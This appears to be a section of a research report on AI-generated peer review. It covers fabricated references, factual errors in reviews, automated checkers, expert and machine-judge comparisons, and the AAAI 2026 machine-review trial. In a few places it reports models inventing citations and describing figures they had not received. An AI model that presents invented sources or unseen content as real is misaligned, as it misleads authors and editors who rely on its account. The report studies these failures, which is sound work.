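Biswas and colleagues ran the 1,356 citations in a random sample of 100 AAAI machine reviews through GPTZero's reference checker. The checker marked eight as "unsure" and two as "fake". The researchers looked up those ten by hand and found that all the works existed. Of the two marked "fake", one was a correctly cited technical manual and the other was a paper cited with the wrong venue.

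So none of the 1,356 citations was fabricated, provided the checker was right about the 1,346 it accepted. Even with no cases in 100 reviews, up to about 3% of AAAI reviews could contain a fabricated reference. The check covered whether the cited works existed, but not whether the reviews described them correctly.

The AAAI system guarded against fabrication by letting the model search the web, instructing it to cite only published work, and having it reread its draft for unclear or incomplete citations. A reviewer who asks a chatbot for related work with its search tool switched off has none of these protections. Still, fabrication rates measured on the chatbots of early 2023, which often invented papers when asked for reading lists, are a poor guide to the chatbots reviewers use now.

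Few studies count fabricated references in the reports that journals receive, and most journals keep those reports private. The Bauwens case shows that such references occur, and the AAAI check shows that a carefully built system can largely avoid them, but neither measures how often they occur when reviewers use ordinary chatbots.

### False statements about the paper are more common

Researchers have better figures for statements that anyone can check against the paper itself, but they count very different things.

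| Source | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, language-processing papers | Comments with a factual error | 4.8% of 6,466 comments |
| Song and colleagues, natural-science papers | Comments with a factual error | 2.5% of 2,585 comments |
| Lin and colleagues | False statements in NeurIPS 2024 reviews | 20 in 1,161 reviews (1.7%) |
| Deng and colleagues | Reviews with a point judged wrong after the authors objected | 36.8% of about 14,100 reviews |

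Song and colleagues built their ReviewFact collection from expert judgements in three earlier datasets, applying one definition of factual error to them all. A comment contains a factual error if it makes a claim about the reviewed paper that the paper does not support. The definition excludes errors of judgement, such as exaggerating a minor flaw, and errors about other papers that the reviewer cites. Of the 308 errors in the language-processing reviews, 149 were misreadings, 145 were claims that the paper lacked something it contained, and 14 were of other kinds.

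The natural-science rate is probably too low. Experts marked 315 comments as incorrect but gave reasons for only 178. Song and colleagues needed those reasons to decide which errors were factual, and they counted 65. If the unexplained errors were factual just as often, the total would be about 115, or 4.4% of comments.

Even a small error rate per comment adds up over a whole report. The natural-science comments come from the collection by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, in which human reports averaged 8.8 criticisms. If each comment independently had a 2.5% chance of containing an error, about 20% of reports of that length would contain at least one. At 4.4%, about a third would.

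These estimates are far above the 1.7% that Lin and colleagues found. Their two annotators checked each review against the paper and may have recorded only clear-cut errors. The experts who judged the language-processing comments had the authors' replies, which point out mistakes that an outsider could easily miss. NeurIPS also publishes mainly the reviews of accepted papers, and misunderstandings may be more common in reviews of rejected ones.

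Deng and colleagues relied even more heavily on the authors' replies. They used language models to find points in ICLR and NeurIPS discussions where authors said outright that a reviewer was wrong, then to infer from the area chair's summary who was right. By this method, 75.7% of the 3,900 papers had received at least one mistaken criticism. But when doctoral students checked a sample of 50 papers, they agreed with only 66.8% of these verdicts. For rejected papers, agreement was 50.0%, no better than chance, because a negative summary often doesn't settle the disputed point. The 36.8% in the table therefore roughly measures how often authors plausibly contest a criticism, and it can't serve as an error rate.

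Deng and colleagues' collection goes back to 2017, and many of its reviews were written before ChatGPT, so frequent false criticism is not a product of language models. It is less clear from these data whether models make it worse. In the language-processing part of ReviewFact, 30 of 405 AI-written comments (7.4%) contained a factual error, compared with 278 of 6,061 human-written ones (4.6%). This gap is weak evidence about today's models because there were only 30 AI errors and the AI comments come from a dataset published in 2024.

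Models have particular trouble with equations and tables. In early tests of the AAAI system, the model misinterpreted both when it had only the PDF, so Biswas and colleagues also gave it a plain-text version with the mathematics spelled out. Survey respondents still reported misread equations and tables in the final reviews.

### Why a false criticism is expensive

A reviewer can write "the authors do not compare their method with a standard baseline" in ten seconds. If the comparison is in an appendix, the authors can refute the claim by pointing to it. A claim that an unnamed earlier study got the same result is harder to refute, because the authors have to search for a study that may not exist and can never quite prove that it doesn't. Bauwens's first thought was that he should have known the four papers.

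Authors can correct an error in a review only if they get to reply. At a conference, they usually have about a week. When a journal rejects a paper, they may have to appeal or submit it elsewhere. Authors invited to revise may be tempted to run an unnecessary analysis, because that can be safer than pointing out a misreading to the reviewer who will judge the revision.

The editor may not settle these disputes either. An area chair with a dozen papers can't reread each one to verify every comment. Deng and colleagues had a language model rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well area chairs' summaries covered the main disputed points. The average was 2.58 for papers with one to four apparently mistaken criticisms and 2.85 for those with five or more. A model's ratings are a crude measure, but they suggest that area chairs leave many disputes between authors and reviewers unresolved.

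A language model's fluency makes the problem of false statements in reviews worse, because editors who can't check a claim have to judge it partly by how specific and confident it sounds. An overworked human reviewer who hasn't read a paper's appendix is more likely to write something vague, which an editor can more easily discount.

### Fabricated references that reviewers miss

Reviewers also miss fabricated references in the papers they review. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 suspect references that GPTZero had found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. GPTZero had scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and found suspect references in about 1.1% of them. In biomedicine, about one paper in 277 had a fabricated reference in early 2026.

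Some of the NeurIPS references should have been easy to spot. One listed its authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe", and another began with "Firstname Lastname" and included a note that an identifier would come later. Ansari classed 66 as completely invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. In four more, the link or identifier led to a real but different paper, which might have reassured a reviewer who clicked on it.

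Not all 100 suspect references cite nonexistent works. One cited a real paper on testing chains of reasoning but left out two of its authors, added another and gave the wrong conference. Such a reference is sloppy and may well come from a model, but a reader could still find the paper. Most of the 53 papers had only one or two suspect references, though a few had four to 13.

Ansari concludes that peer review includes no effective check of citations. That is fair, but it would be unreasonable to expect reviewers to check every reference by hand. If the scanned papers averaged 50 references each, they contained about 242,000, and roughly one in 2,400 was suspect. A reviewer who spent a minute on each reference would need about 40 hours to find a suspect one. Reviewers mostly look at references they know or that matter to the argument, which is a sensible use of their time but leaves the rest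 unchecked.

### Automatic checks of references

Ansari recommends that conferences require an automatic citation check when authors submit. Journals could run the same check on a review before sending it to the authors, and it would probably have caught the four papers recommended to Bauwens. Software can look up a title in scholarly databases far faster than a person can, and whether a work exists usually has a definite answer.

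A person still needs to check the results. In the AAAI sample, GPTZero's tool flagged nine entirely correct citations, or about 0.7%. At that rate, a scan of 242,000 references would produce about 1,600 false alarms alongside the 100 genuine problems. Acting only on references labelled "fake" would cut the false alarms to about 180, still more than the real cases. The rates for papers may differ, since authors cite more manuals, theses and old books than the AAAI system did. GPTZero's staff verified the NeurIPS cases, and a conference that rejected papers without that step would punish many innocent authors.

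Fabricated references can also spread from one paper to another and come to look real. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS cases to an early version of another paper, which contained the same false reference before its authors corrected it. He suggests that a language model learned the reference from that version. A checker that accepts any mention on the web as proof could also take a false reference for a real one, so it should look for the work itself or a publisher's record of it.

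Checking that a cited paper exists does not show whether it supports the claim attached to it. Many reviewers also don't give full references. They may write, for example, that the authors "ignore recent work on this problem" without naming a paper that could be looked up.

### Automatic checks of claims

Checking a criticism against the paper is much harder, because reviewers often combine several claims in one comment or imply them in a question, and the evidence may be anywhere in the paper.

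Song and colleagues' system, PremiseCheck, checks a review comment in two steps. A language model first rewrites the comment as one to six plain statements, without seeing the paper. A cheaper model then reads the paper and estimates the probability that each statement is true. The comment gets the score of its least likely statement, because one false premise is enough to make it wrong. In one case, a reviewer complained that a paper had no summary of its takeaways. The system gave that statement a probability of 0.04, and the authors had replied that each experimental section ended with one.

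PremiseCheck's most expensive set-up costs about 1.1 cents per comment on language-processing papers, roughly half as much as having GPT-5.5 read the paper each time. Arbuzov and colleagues counted 125,048 ICLR 2027 reviews. If each contained ten comments, checking every comment would cost about $14,000, which a large conference could afford.

Accuracy is the greater obstacle. When given a random pair of comments, one false and one correct, PremiseCheck ranked the false one as more suspicious 63% to 69% of the time, depending on the field, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5 did about as well. Among the 5% of comments on language-processing papers ranked most suspicious, errors were two to three times as common as in a random selection. Flagging those comments therefore caught only 10% to 15% of the errors, and because only 4.8% of all comments were wrong, about 10% to 14% of the flags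 were right.

A short list of suspicious comments for each paper might be more useful to an area chair. When PremiseCheck examined all the comments in a review together, the three it ranked most suspicious for each paper included a real error for 40% of the papers whose reviews contained one, compared with 29% for GPT-5.5.

Lin and colleagues trained their own detectors on planted errors. They had a language model alter sentences in real reviews, for example by changing a number or exaggerating a result, and discarded changes that left the meaning intact. One detector, trained on altered ICLR reviews, was tested on a set of NeurIPS reviews, about half of which contained planted errors, and 87% of its flags were correct. On the 1,161 real reviews, it caught all 20 with errors but also flagged 252 others, so only 7% of its flags were correct. The percentage fell partly because real errors were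 much rarer than planted ones. Some false alarms also occurred because reviewers had repeated exaggerated claims made by the papers' authors.

Claude Opus 4.7, which had no special training for the task, did far better on those real reviews. It caught 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged only three of the other 1,141. Because there were only 20 errors to find, its true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 65% to 95%. These errors were probably also plainer than those in ReviewFact. Song and colleagues' annotators examined 50 errors that PremiseCheck had missed in language-processing reviews and found the expert's original label questionable in 20. A good model may already catch a swapped number or a false quotation reliably, but experts disagree about whether a reviewer has misunderstood an argument.

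These tools are safest when reviewers use them before submitting their reports. A reviewer who has just read the paper can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, and nobody else needs to know about it. An area chair using the same tool may lose confidence in a reviewer because of a false alarm, or trust a false criticism because the software didn't flag it. Whoever does the checking should see the specific statement in doubt and the relevant passage of the paper, not just a score. That would also help with mistakes that favour the authors, such as the misread accuracy table, because the authors have no incentive to point them out.

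## How machine reviews compare with expert human reviews

A review with no false statements can still be poor if its criticisms are trivial or miss the paper's main flaw. Researchers have compared machine reviews with human ones by asking scientists to rate individual criticisms, asking judges to compare whole reviews, and planting errors in papers to see how many a reviewer finds. The results conflict, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in which human reviewers and models were compared.

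### Single criticisms, rated by experts

In the largest comparison of individual criticisms, Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in their own subfields. Some came from the papers' original reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each model could open the paper's supplementary files and code, run programs and search the web, excluding the publisher's sites. Each could make at most five criticisms per paper and had to support each criticism with quotations.

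The scientists rated each criticism in up to three steps. First, they decided whether it was correct, meaning that the problem existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly. If so, they rated it as significant, marginally significant or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether there was enough evidence for it. A criticism counted as "fully positive" only if it was correct, significant and well supported.

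For example, GPT-5.2 wrote that a particle physics paper from CERN didn't document its curve fitting well enough for outsiders to reproduce the result. The expert agreed that the details were missing, so the criticism passes the first step. But the expert also called it irrelevant, because research teams at CERN keep such details internally and nobody expects to see them in a paper. The criticism therefore fails the second step, and its evidence no longer matters. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air-quality study had ignored a known bias in its pollution data. That criticism fails the first step, because the study corrected for the bias with an equation and several lines of explanation.

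| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct criticisms (0 to 2) | Sufficient evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The experts themselves chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. All three models were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms mattered more. About 70% of GPT-5.2's correct criticisms were fully positive (60.0/86.2), compared with 52% of the best human's. Only GPT-5.2 had a statistically significant overall lead over the best human.

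The limit of five criticisms probably helped the models, because a reviewer limited to five points will leave out typos, while a human who lists them to help the authors lowers their percentage. Kim, Yoon and colleagues instead call the limit a stricter bar. The best human reviewers received 544 fully positive ratings in total and GPT-5.2 received 259, so an author would get about twice as many good points from the best human reviewer, along with more weak ones. The third step may also have favoured the models, since only they had instructions to attach quotations.

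The experts also compared whole reviews, and here GPT-5.2 did less well. They judged its review at least as good as the lowest-rated human's on 73.4% of papers, but at least as good as the best human's on only 48.6%. Claude and Gemini did as well as the best human, or better, on about 30%.

### What the models notice and miss

The experts' comments help explain why a review full of significant points could still lose the comparison. Kim, Yoon and colleagues sorted 260 complaints about the models into 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common was ignorance of a field's norms (54 comments), as in the CERN example, followed by demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope (46) and claims that something was missing when the paper contained it (37). According to the researchers, models make these false claims because they summarize what they have read, and lose details, when a paper's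 files exceed what they can hold at once.

The experts also made 132 favourable comments, mostly about models doing work that people find tedious, such as checking statistical assumptions, comparing sections for inconsistencies and reading the authors' code. In a paper on simulating electrons, GPT-5.2 detected that the main text and the algorithm seemed to describe different versions of the central formula, so readers couldn't tell which one the authors had used. No other reviewer caught it. The expert was impressed and admitted to rarely checking code because it takes so long.

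About a quarter of the models' criticisms (26.0%) had no counterpart in any human review of the same paper. The experts rated 81.8% of these correct, close to the 84.4% for criticisms that a human had also made, though somewhat fewer were highly significant. All three models together made only 46.3% of the human reviewers' criticisms. They commented on the same parts of the paper 83.0% of the time, but often raised different objections to the same figure.

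The models agreed with one another much more than the human reviewers did. The overlap figures given earlier, 21% for models and 3% for humans, are percentages of all possible pairs of criticisms from two reviews, not of the criticisms themselves. Longer lists lower the percentage, because two lists of nine criticisms make 81 pairs while two lists of four make only 16. Machine reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms, so each criticism matched about 0.9 (0.21 × 4.2) criticisms in another model's review. Human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms, and each matched about 0.3 in another human's review.

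On this measure, the models repeated one another about three times as much as people did, rather than seven times. But 0.9 is still so high that two models seem to have agreed on most of their points, even allowing for criticisms that match more than one other.

Replacing one human reviewer with a model would only slightly reduce the variety of criticisms. A human's criticism had a counterpart in a given machine review 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.8% in another human's review. Replacing all three human reviewers would reduce variety much more, which is why Kim, Yoon and colleagues recommend using models in addition to human reviewers.

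### Whole reviews against paid experts

King and Worthington compared whole reviews and chose unusually good human ones. The papers they used came from rapidPeer, which pays experts to review university researchers' drafts before submission. rapidPeer asks for at least a page and a half to two pages of constructive suggestions covering the whole paper, and reviewers who do well can expect more paid work. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high. The sample contains all 124 eligible papers submitted between 2019 and 2026, with 134 human reviews. King and Worthington believe people wrote all the reviews, because many predate ChatGPT and neither style nor quality changed over time.

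Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice. For one review, it received the anonymized manuscript and the instructions given to the human reviewers, but no tools. For the other, it had a purpose-written prompt and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review. GPT-5.5 then compared the human and machine reviews. It first listed the topics relevant to each paper, so that a paper without figures wouldn't be judged on them, then compared the reviews on those topics and overall. Former editors of major journals judged a sample of the pairs of reviews without knowing which review was which.

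King and Worthington report that Claude won by wide margins on every criterion they measured. They had expected a mixed result.

This is strong evidence that a recent model can give authors better comments than one good expert. It is weaker evidence about reviewing for a journal. RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal or meets its standard, so they weren't trying to advise an editor as a journal reviewer does. It also asks them to be comprehensive, which is much easier for a model than for a person with limited time. Li adds that former editors can't really judge a review's scientific depth unless they read the paper as closely as its authors or reviewers do.

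### Comparisons at journals

Results are more mixed for journals' own manuscripts. *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 77 human and 41 machine reviews of 40 papers submitted to a cardiology journal, which had accepted half of them. The machine reviews came from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Two investigators rewrote every review in the same format to hide its origin. Two editors then scored the reviews on seven qualities, such as precision, balance and useful suggestions. The machine reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 and the human ones 11.4. The machine reviews scored higher on all seven qualities, and the difference was statistically significant on six, although the number given in the abstract is five.

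The study's main measure was agreement with the journal's decision. The machine reviews agreed with it on 67.5% of papers, and the majority of the human reviewers agreed with it on 71.9%. Zancanaro and colleagues conclude that the machines were no worse, but with only 40 papers, the 4.4-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 21 points. The measure also favours the humans, because the editors had read the human reviews before deciding. On the other hand, the models could search the web and all the papers were eventually published somewhere, so a model might have found the final version of a paper it was reviewing.

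For *How do authors want to use AI for review?* (2026), Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi gave biologists a machine review of a paper of theirs that human reviewers had already assessed for Review Commons, which reviews preprints independently of any journal. The 109 authors who rated both found the human reviews more critical, detailed, constructive, insightful and evidence-based, and the two about equal in clarity and politeness. Two of the researchers had founded qed, the company that made the AI tool, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

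But the authors knew which review was which, and were comparing one machine report with the combined comments of, typically, three people. When asked to vote on how they would like AI to be used, they most often chose checking their own manuscripts before submission. Few wanted a journal that relied mainly on machine reviews, even with an editor in charge.

Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok also favoured human reviewers. According to King and Worthington, they studied 119 articles in *BMJ Open* and found that the human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. They conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context.

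*Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* (Moshirfar, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that most strongly favours human reviewers. It compared GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 with 324 ophthalmologists on 300 manuscripts. The ophthalmologists recommended rejecting 73% of the manuscripts, and each model recommended rejecting 2%. Two observers who didn't know who had written the comments scored their specificity from 0 to 3. The ophthalmologists' comments averaged 2.35, and each model's averaged 1.00. GPT-4o mentioned novelty in 75% of its reviews and sample size in 60%, often repeating limitations that the authors had already acknowledged.

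These models were weak reviewers by the standards of 2026. Their two-sentence prompt asked only for "major positive or negative comments" and a recommendation, but the scoring also rewarded line numbers and references. The study is good evidence against pasting a manuscript into an old chatbot with a vague request, as some reviewers have done, but we can learn little from it about how well a model can review at its best.

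### When a machine is the judge

Expert judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers have a model compare the reviews instead. This risks favouring machine reviews for reasons unrelated to their quality. King and Worthington write that models may score text higher when it is written in the style of other models, and may give high marks to fluent comments that have little to do with the paper.

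King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company than the reviewer, tested how much style mattered by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. These steps deal well with style but not with shared taste. Two models may both rate a missing robustness check as important when a specialist would not. Li raises the same objection, citing Baumann and colleagues' criticism that AIs think alike. The former editors' verdicts are therefore stronger evidence than GPT-5.5's, even though the editors judged only a sample.

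Kim, Yoon and colleagues provide unusually useful evidence on machine judges because they used both experts and a model to judge reviews. After the expert study, they built an automatic benchmark in which a model rates new machine reviews of 78 papers by the same three steps. The table shows the share of criticisms that each kind of judge rated fully positive.

| Reviewer | Expert judges | Machine judge |
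|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The machine judge ranked the three models in the same order but scored two of them much higher. The reviews weren't identical, which may account for some of the gap, but a 29-point jump is hard to explain that way. The jump is also more than twice GPT-5.2's lead over the best human reviewer. On the same benchmark, the researchers' own reviewing service scored 95.5% and a rival scored 59.8%, and these figures deserve the same caution.

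It is easy for a machine judge to agree with experts about whether a criticism is correct, because most criticisms are. When the researchers checked their machine judges against experts, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts 87.9% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 85.8% of the time. Two experts independently rated 908 of the criticisms, and the published figures imply that both called 743 correct and 36 incorrect, and that they split on the other 129. A judge who called every criticism correct would have agreed with an expert about 89% of the time.

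The same figures show that the experts found it hard to identify wrong criticisms. Both experts rejected only 22% of the 165 criticisms that at least one of them rejected. Small differences in reviewers' correctness, including the six-point gap between GPT-5.2 and the best human, therefore depend partly on who did the rating.

A model can also overestimate how often human reviewers are wrong. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), a model searched papers for passages that refuted their reviewers' claims. Of the claims on which it gave a clear verdict, it classified 34.2% as refuted, well above the 8% to 21% that experts judged incorrect in the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues. One likely reason is that the model read the final versions of the papers. If a reviewer complained about a missing experiment and the authors then added it, the complaint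 would look false.

### Planted errors

Planting errors in a paper avoids most of these problems, because researchers know what the reviewer should find. Someone still has to decide whether a review mentions the error, but that is much easier than judging whether the review is good. For *Beyond Imitation* (2026), Teo, Yamada and colleagues planted 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 AI conference papers and had OpenAI's o3 model check the reviews. On unaltered papers, o3 correctly reported that a review had found no planted error 99.9% of the time. It recognized 86.8% of the planted errors that reviews had found, so a reviewer that caught 60% would appear to catch about 52%.

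Teo and colleagues also had a model map how each paper's claims and evidence depend on one another, to tell errors in a main claim from errors in a minor detail. Reviewing systems found more of the errors close to a main claim. However, planted errors can be unnaturally easy to spot. Human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 planted errors didn't fit the sentences around them, though only 8% were obviously written by AI.

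Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting information instead of changing it. Detection rates therefore depend heavily on how subtle the planted errors are, and a score of 71% on one test can't be compared with 60% on another.

| System | Planted errors found | Comments on the ten papers |
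|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial reviewing tools. Refine.ink cost about $50 per paper, compared with about $0.30 for GPT-5.5, but it found some errors that the general-purpose models missed.

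The systems that found more errors generally made more comments. GPT-5.5 made 51 per paper at its best setting, and nobody checked how many were right. The original papers also had flaws, so a comment that doesn't match a planted error may still be correct. But an author who had to answer all 51 could reasonably share Heng Li's worry about machine-generated lists. Claude Opus 4.8 found 19 fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but made fewer than half as many comments, which some editors would prefer.

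Running the same model three times found no additional errors, which supports the concern that a model misses the same errors each time. Combining different models worked much better. The general-purpose models together found 91 of the 100 errors, and the two commercial tools raised the total to 93. The models' misses were still far from independent. The nine general-purpose entries on Litvak's leaderboard all missed the same nine errors. If their misses had been independent, all nine would have missed fewer than one error in 1,000.

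All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before collecting data, and a statement that the authors had reported every measure. Without these, readers can't tell whether the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked, which a careful reviewer would ask about.

Detection rates also varied widely by type of error in other planted-error tests. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, but the rate ranged from 22% to 80% depending on the type of error. Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% of the errors when set up one way and 53.3% when set up another. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a system built for reviewing, found 40.7%, about 21 percentage points below the best single model.

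Results are worse when finding an error requires following an argument. Dycke and Gurevych (2026) state their conclusion in their title, *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that models missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they hadn't received. When the researchers supplied the figures, the scores rose slightly and the models found fewer errors.

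Human reviewers also do badly on such tests. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment in which reviewers of clinical trial papers found an average of three out of nine planted errors, and nearly a quarter found one or none. In the 1998 experiment described earlier, reviewers found two out of eight. Most of the systems in Litvak's test did better, but on different errors in different papers, so the comparison is only suggestive. Li, who mentions a study by Brian and colleagues that compared reviewers on errors planted in clinical trials, accepts that spotting errors is a strength of AI but thinks tests with planted errors have little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences.

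### Why the results conflict

The comparisons of reviews differ in almost everything that could affect the outcome:

| Study | Machine reviewer | Human side | Judges | Better rated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Yoon and colleagues | GPT-5.2 with files, code and web search | Best reviewer of each Nature-family paper | Specialists | Machine on single criticisms, about even on whole reviews |
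| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 | One paid expert | GPT-5.5 and former editors | Machine |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with web search | Ordinary journal reviewers, one at a time | Two editors | Machine |
| Lemberger and colleagues | qed, version 1.0 | Usually three reviewers combined | The papers' authors | Human |
| Moshirfar and colleagues | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 with a short prompt | Ordinary journal reviewers | Two observers | Human |

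Differences in the models and their instructions probably explain much of the gap between the results of Moshirfar and colleagues and those of the studies that favour machines. A chatbot given a two-sentence prompt works under very different conditions from a newer model that can open the data files. But newer models don't improve on every measure. On the benchmark by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 made 39.0% of the human criticisms that two experts had both rated fully positive, compared with 38.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2, with 26.6% against 32.3%. The limit of five criticisms explains part of GPT-5.4's lower score, which rose to 42.3% when the model could make up to 15.

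The result also depends on how many human reviewers the machine is compared with. A machine's review could be better than each reviewer's in the study by Lemberger and colleagues but worse than all three together. An editor deciding whether to replace a whole panel needs the comparison with all three, while one who can find only two reviewers and is considering a machine as the third would learn more from a comparison with a single reviewer.

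Judges also value different things. Editors who haven't studied a paper can reward a review for being clear, balanced and specific, but may not notice that its main demand makes no sense in the field. Authors would notice, but they may resent the reviewer who asks for the most work. Even so, authors at the AAAI conference preferred machine reviews on more criteria than they preferred human ones. Specialists who didn't write the paper are probably the best judges, and they rated GPT-5.2 and human reviewers nearly even.

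The conflict over accuracy is the hardest to resolve. King and Worthington found that Claude Opus 4.8 made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate, while the specialists found all three models wrong more often than the best human reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than the models the specialists rated. It also worked from a manuscript alone, while the earlier models had to keep track of supplementary files and code and often lost details in them.

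The comparison may also depend on the field. King and Worthington's evidence comes mainly from the social sciences, while the specialists worked in physics, biology and medicine. Many of the specialists' complaints were about conventions that newcomers would have to learn from colleagues, such as what a CERN team keeps private. Clinical trials have published reporting standards that a model can check a paper against line by line, so machine reviewers may do better there than in fields with unwritten rules.

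## Machine reviews and feedback run by conferences and journals

Most comparisons of machine and human reviews used papers that editors had already judged or that authors had not yet submitted, but some conferences and journals have run models on live submissions. A venue that does this can choose the model, write its instructions, agree with the AI company on how to protect the manuscripts, and decide who reads the output. It controls none of this when reviewers use chatbots privately.

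### A machine review for every AAAI paper

The AAAI conference ran the largest of these trials. Its 2026 review process lasted from August to November 2025. It began with more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and needed a committee of over 28,000 people. Biswas and colleagues found that simply asking a model to review a paper didn't produce good reviews, so they divided the work into five stages, each with its own instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed the stages in order, with access to its earlier findings at each stage.

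To test the design, the researchers later used a model to insert 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference. The table shows what GPT-5 examined at each stage and how many errors of each kind it found with a single prompt and with the full system.

| Stage | What the model examined | Extra tool | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | The problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and the support for the main claim | – | 35% | 67% |
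| Presentation | Clarity and organization | – | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | Comparisons, data, measures and statistics | Running code | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | Equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables | Running code | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | Related work, novelty and missing comparisons | Web search | 26% | 45% |
| All errors | – | – | 43% | 64% |

The model could run code to check a calculation instead of judging whether it looked right. For its literature search, it was told to use only published work, not preprints. This keeps unreviewed work out of the references, but machine-learning researchers often post papers months before a conference publishes them, so the work closest to a new method may well be a preprint.

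After the five stages, GPT-5 combined its findings into a draft review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and incomplete citations, and wrote a final version. The significance stage had found 53% of the planted significance errors, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%.

The researchers inspected the output at two points. They first ran about 30% of the papers, some 6,900, through the five stages and looked at the results before continuing. They can hardly have checked this batch closely, because the system generated all the reviews in less than a day. At the end, a second OpenAI model screened every review for offensive language, signs of bias, missing sections and details that revealed the authors' identities, and the researchers read the reviews it flagged. They found several papers that broke the anonymity rules and a few with possible ethical problems, such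 as software licence violations.

However, the screening model received only the reviews, not the papers, so it couldn't check whether a criticism was true. For most reviews, the only check on accuracy was GPT-5's own critique of its draft. The later check of 100 reviews covered only their references.

The exercise cost less than $1 per paper, or under $23,000 for all 22,977. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the computing. A large conference could easily afford this without a donation.

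AAAI labelled the machine reviews, left out scores and recommendations, and replaced no human reviewers. In the first phase, each paper received one machine review and at least two human reviews. Area chairs and senior committee members could use all of these reviews to decide which papers to advance. Authors could respond to the reviews, including the machine review, only if their paper reached the second phase. A mistaken criticism from a machine or a human could therefore contribute to an early rejection before the authors could correct it.

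### What authors and committee members thought of it

Biswas and colleagues invited authors and committee members to rate individual reviews by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. Machine reviews did better on six of nine criteria. The table shows their five largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

| Criterion | Better rated | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|---|
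| Identifying technical errors | Machine | 0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | Machine | 0.61 |
| Suggesting better presentation | Machine | 0.54 |
| Suggesting better research design | Machine | 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | Machine | 0.48 |
| Not overemphasizing minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| Not making technical errors | Human | 0.22 |
| Not making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

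Each of the 5,834 responses is a questionnaire about a single review, so one person could have filled in several. Participation was voluntary, and authors returned only 575 questionnaires about machine reviews, which cover at most one paper in 40. Of the respondents, 57.8% said they had expected the machine reviews to be useful. Afterwards, 53.9% judged them useful and 20.2% did not. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 machine-learning researchers, who were split on whether conferences should produce official machine reviews.

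The overall differences also combine ratings from authors and committee members in unequal proportions. Authors returned 29% of the questionnaires about machine reviews but 65% of those about human reviews. If authors gave every review a 0 for thoroughness and committee members gave every review a 1, the machine reviews would average 0.71 and the human ones 0.35, solely because of who filled in the questionnaires. Biswas and colleagues also compared the ratings within each group and found that authors preferred the machine reviews more strongly than committee members did. The preference is therefore probably real, but the table doesn't reliably show its size.

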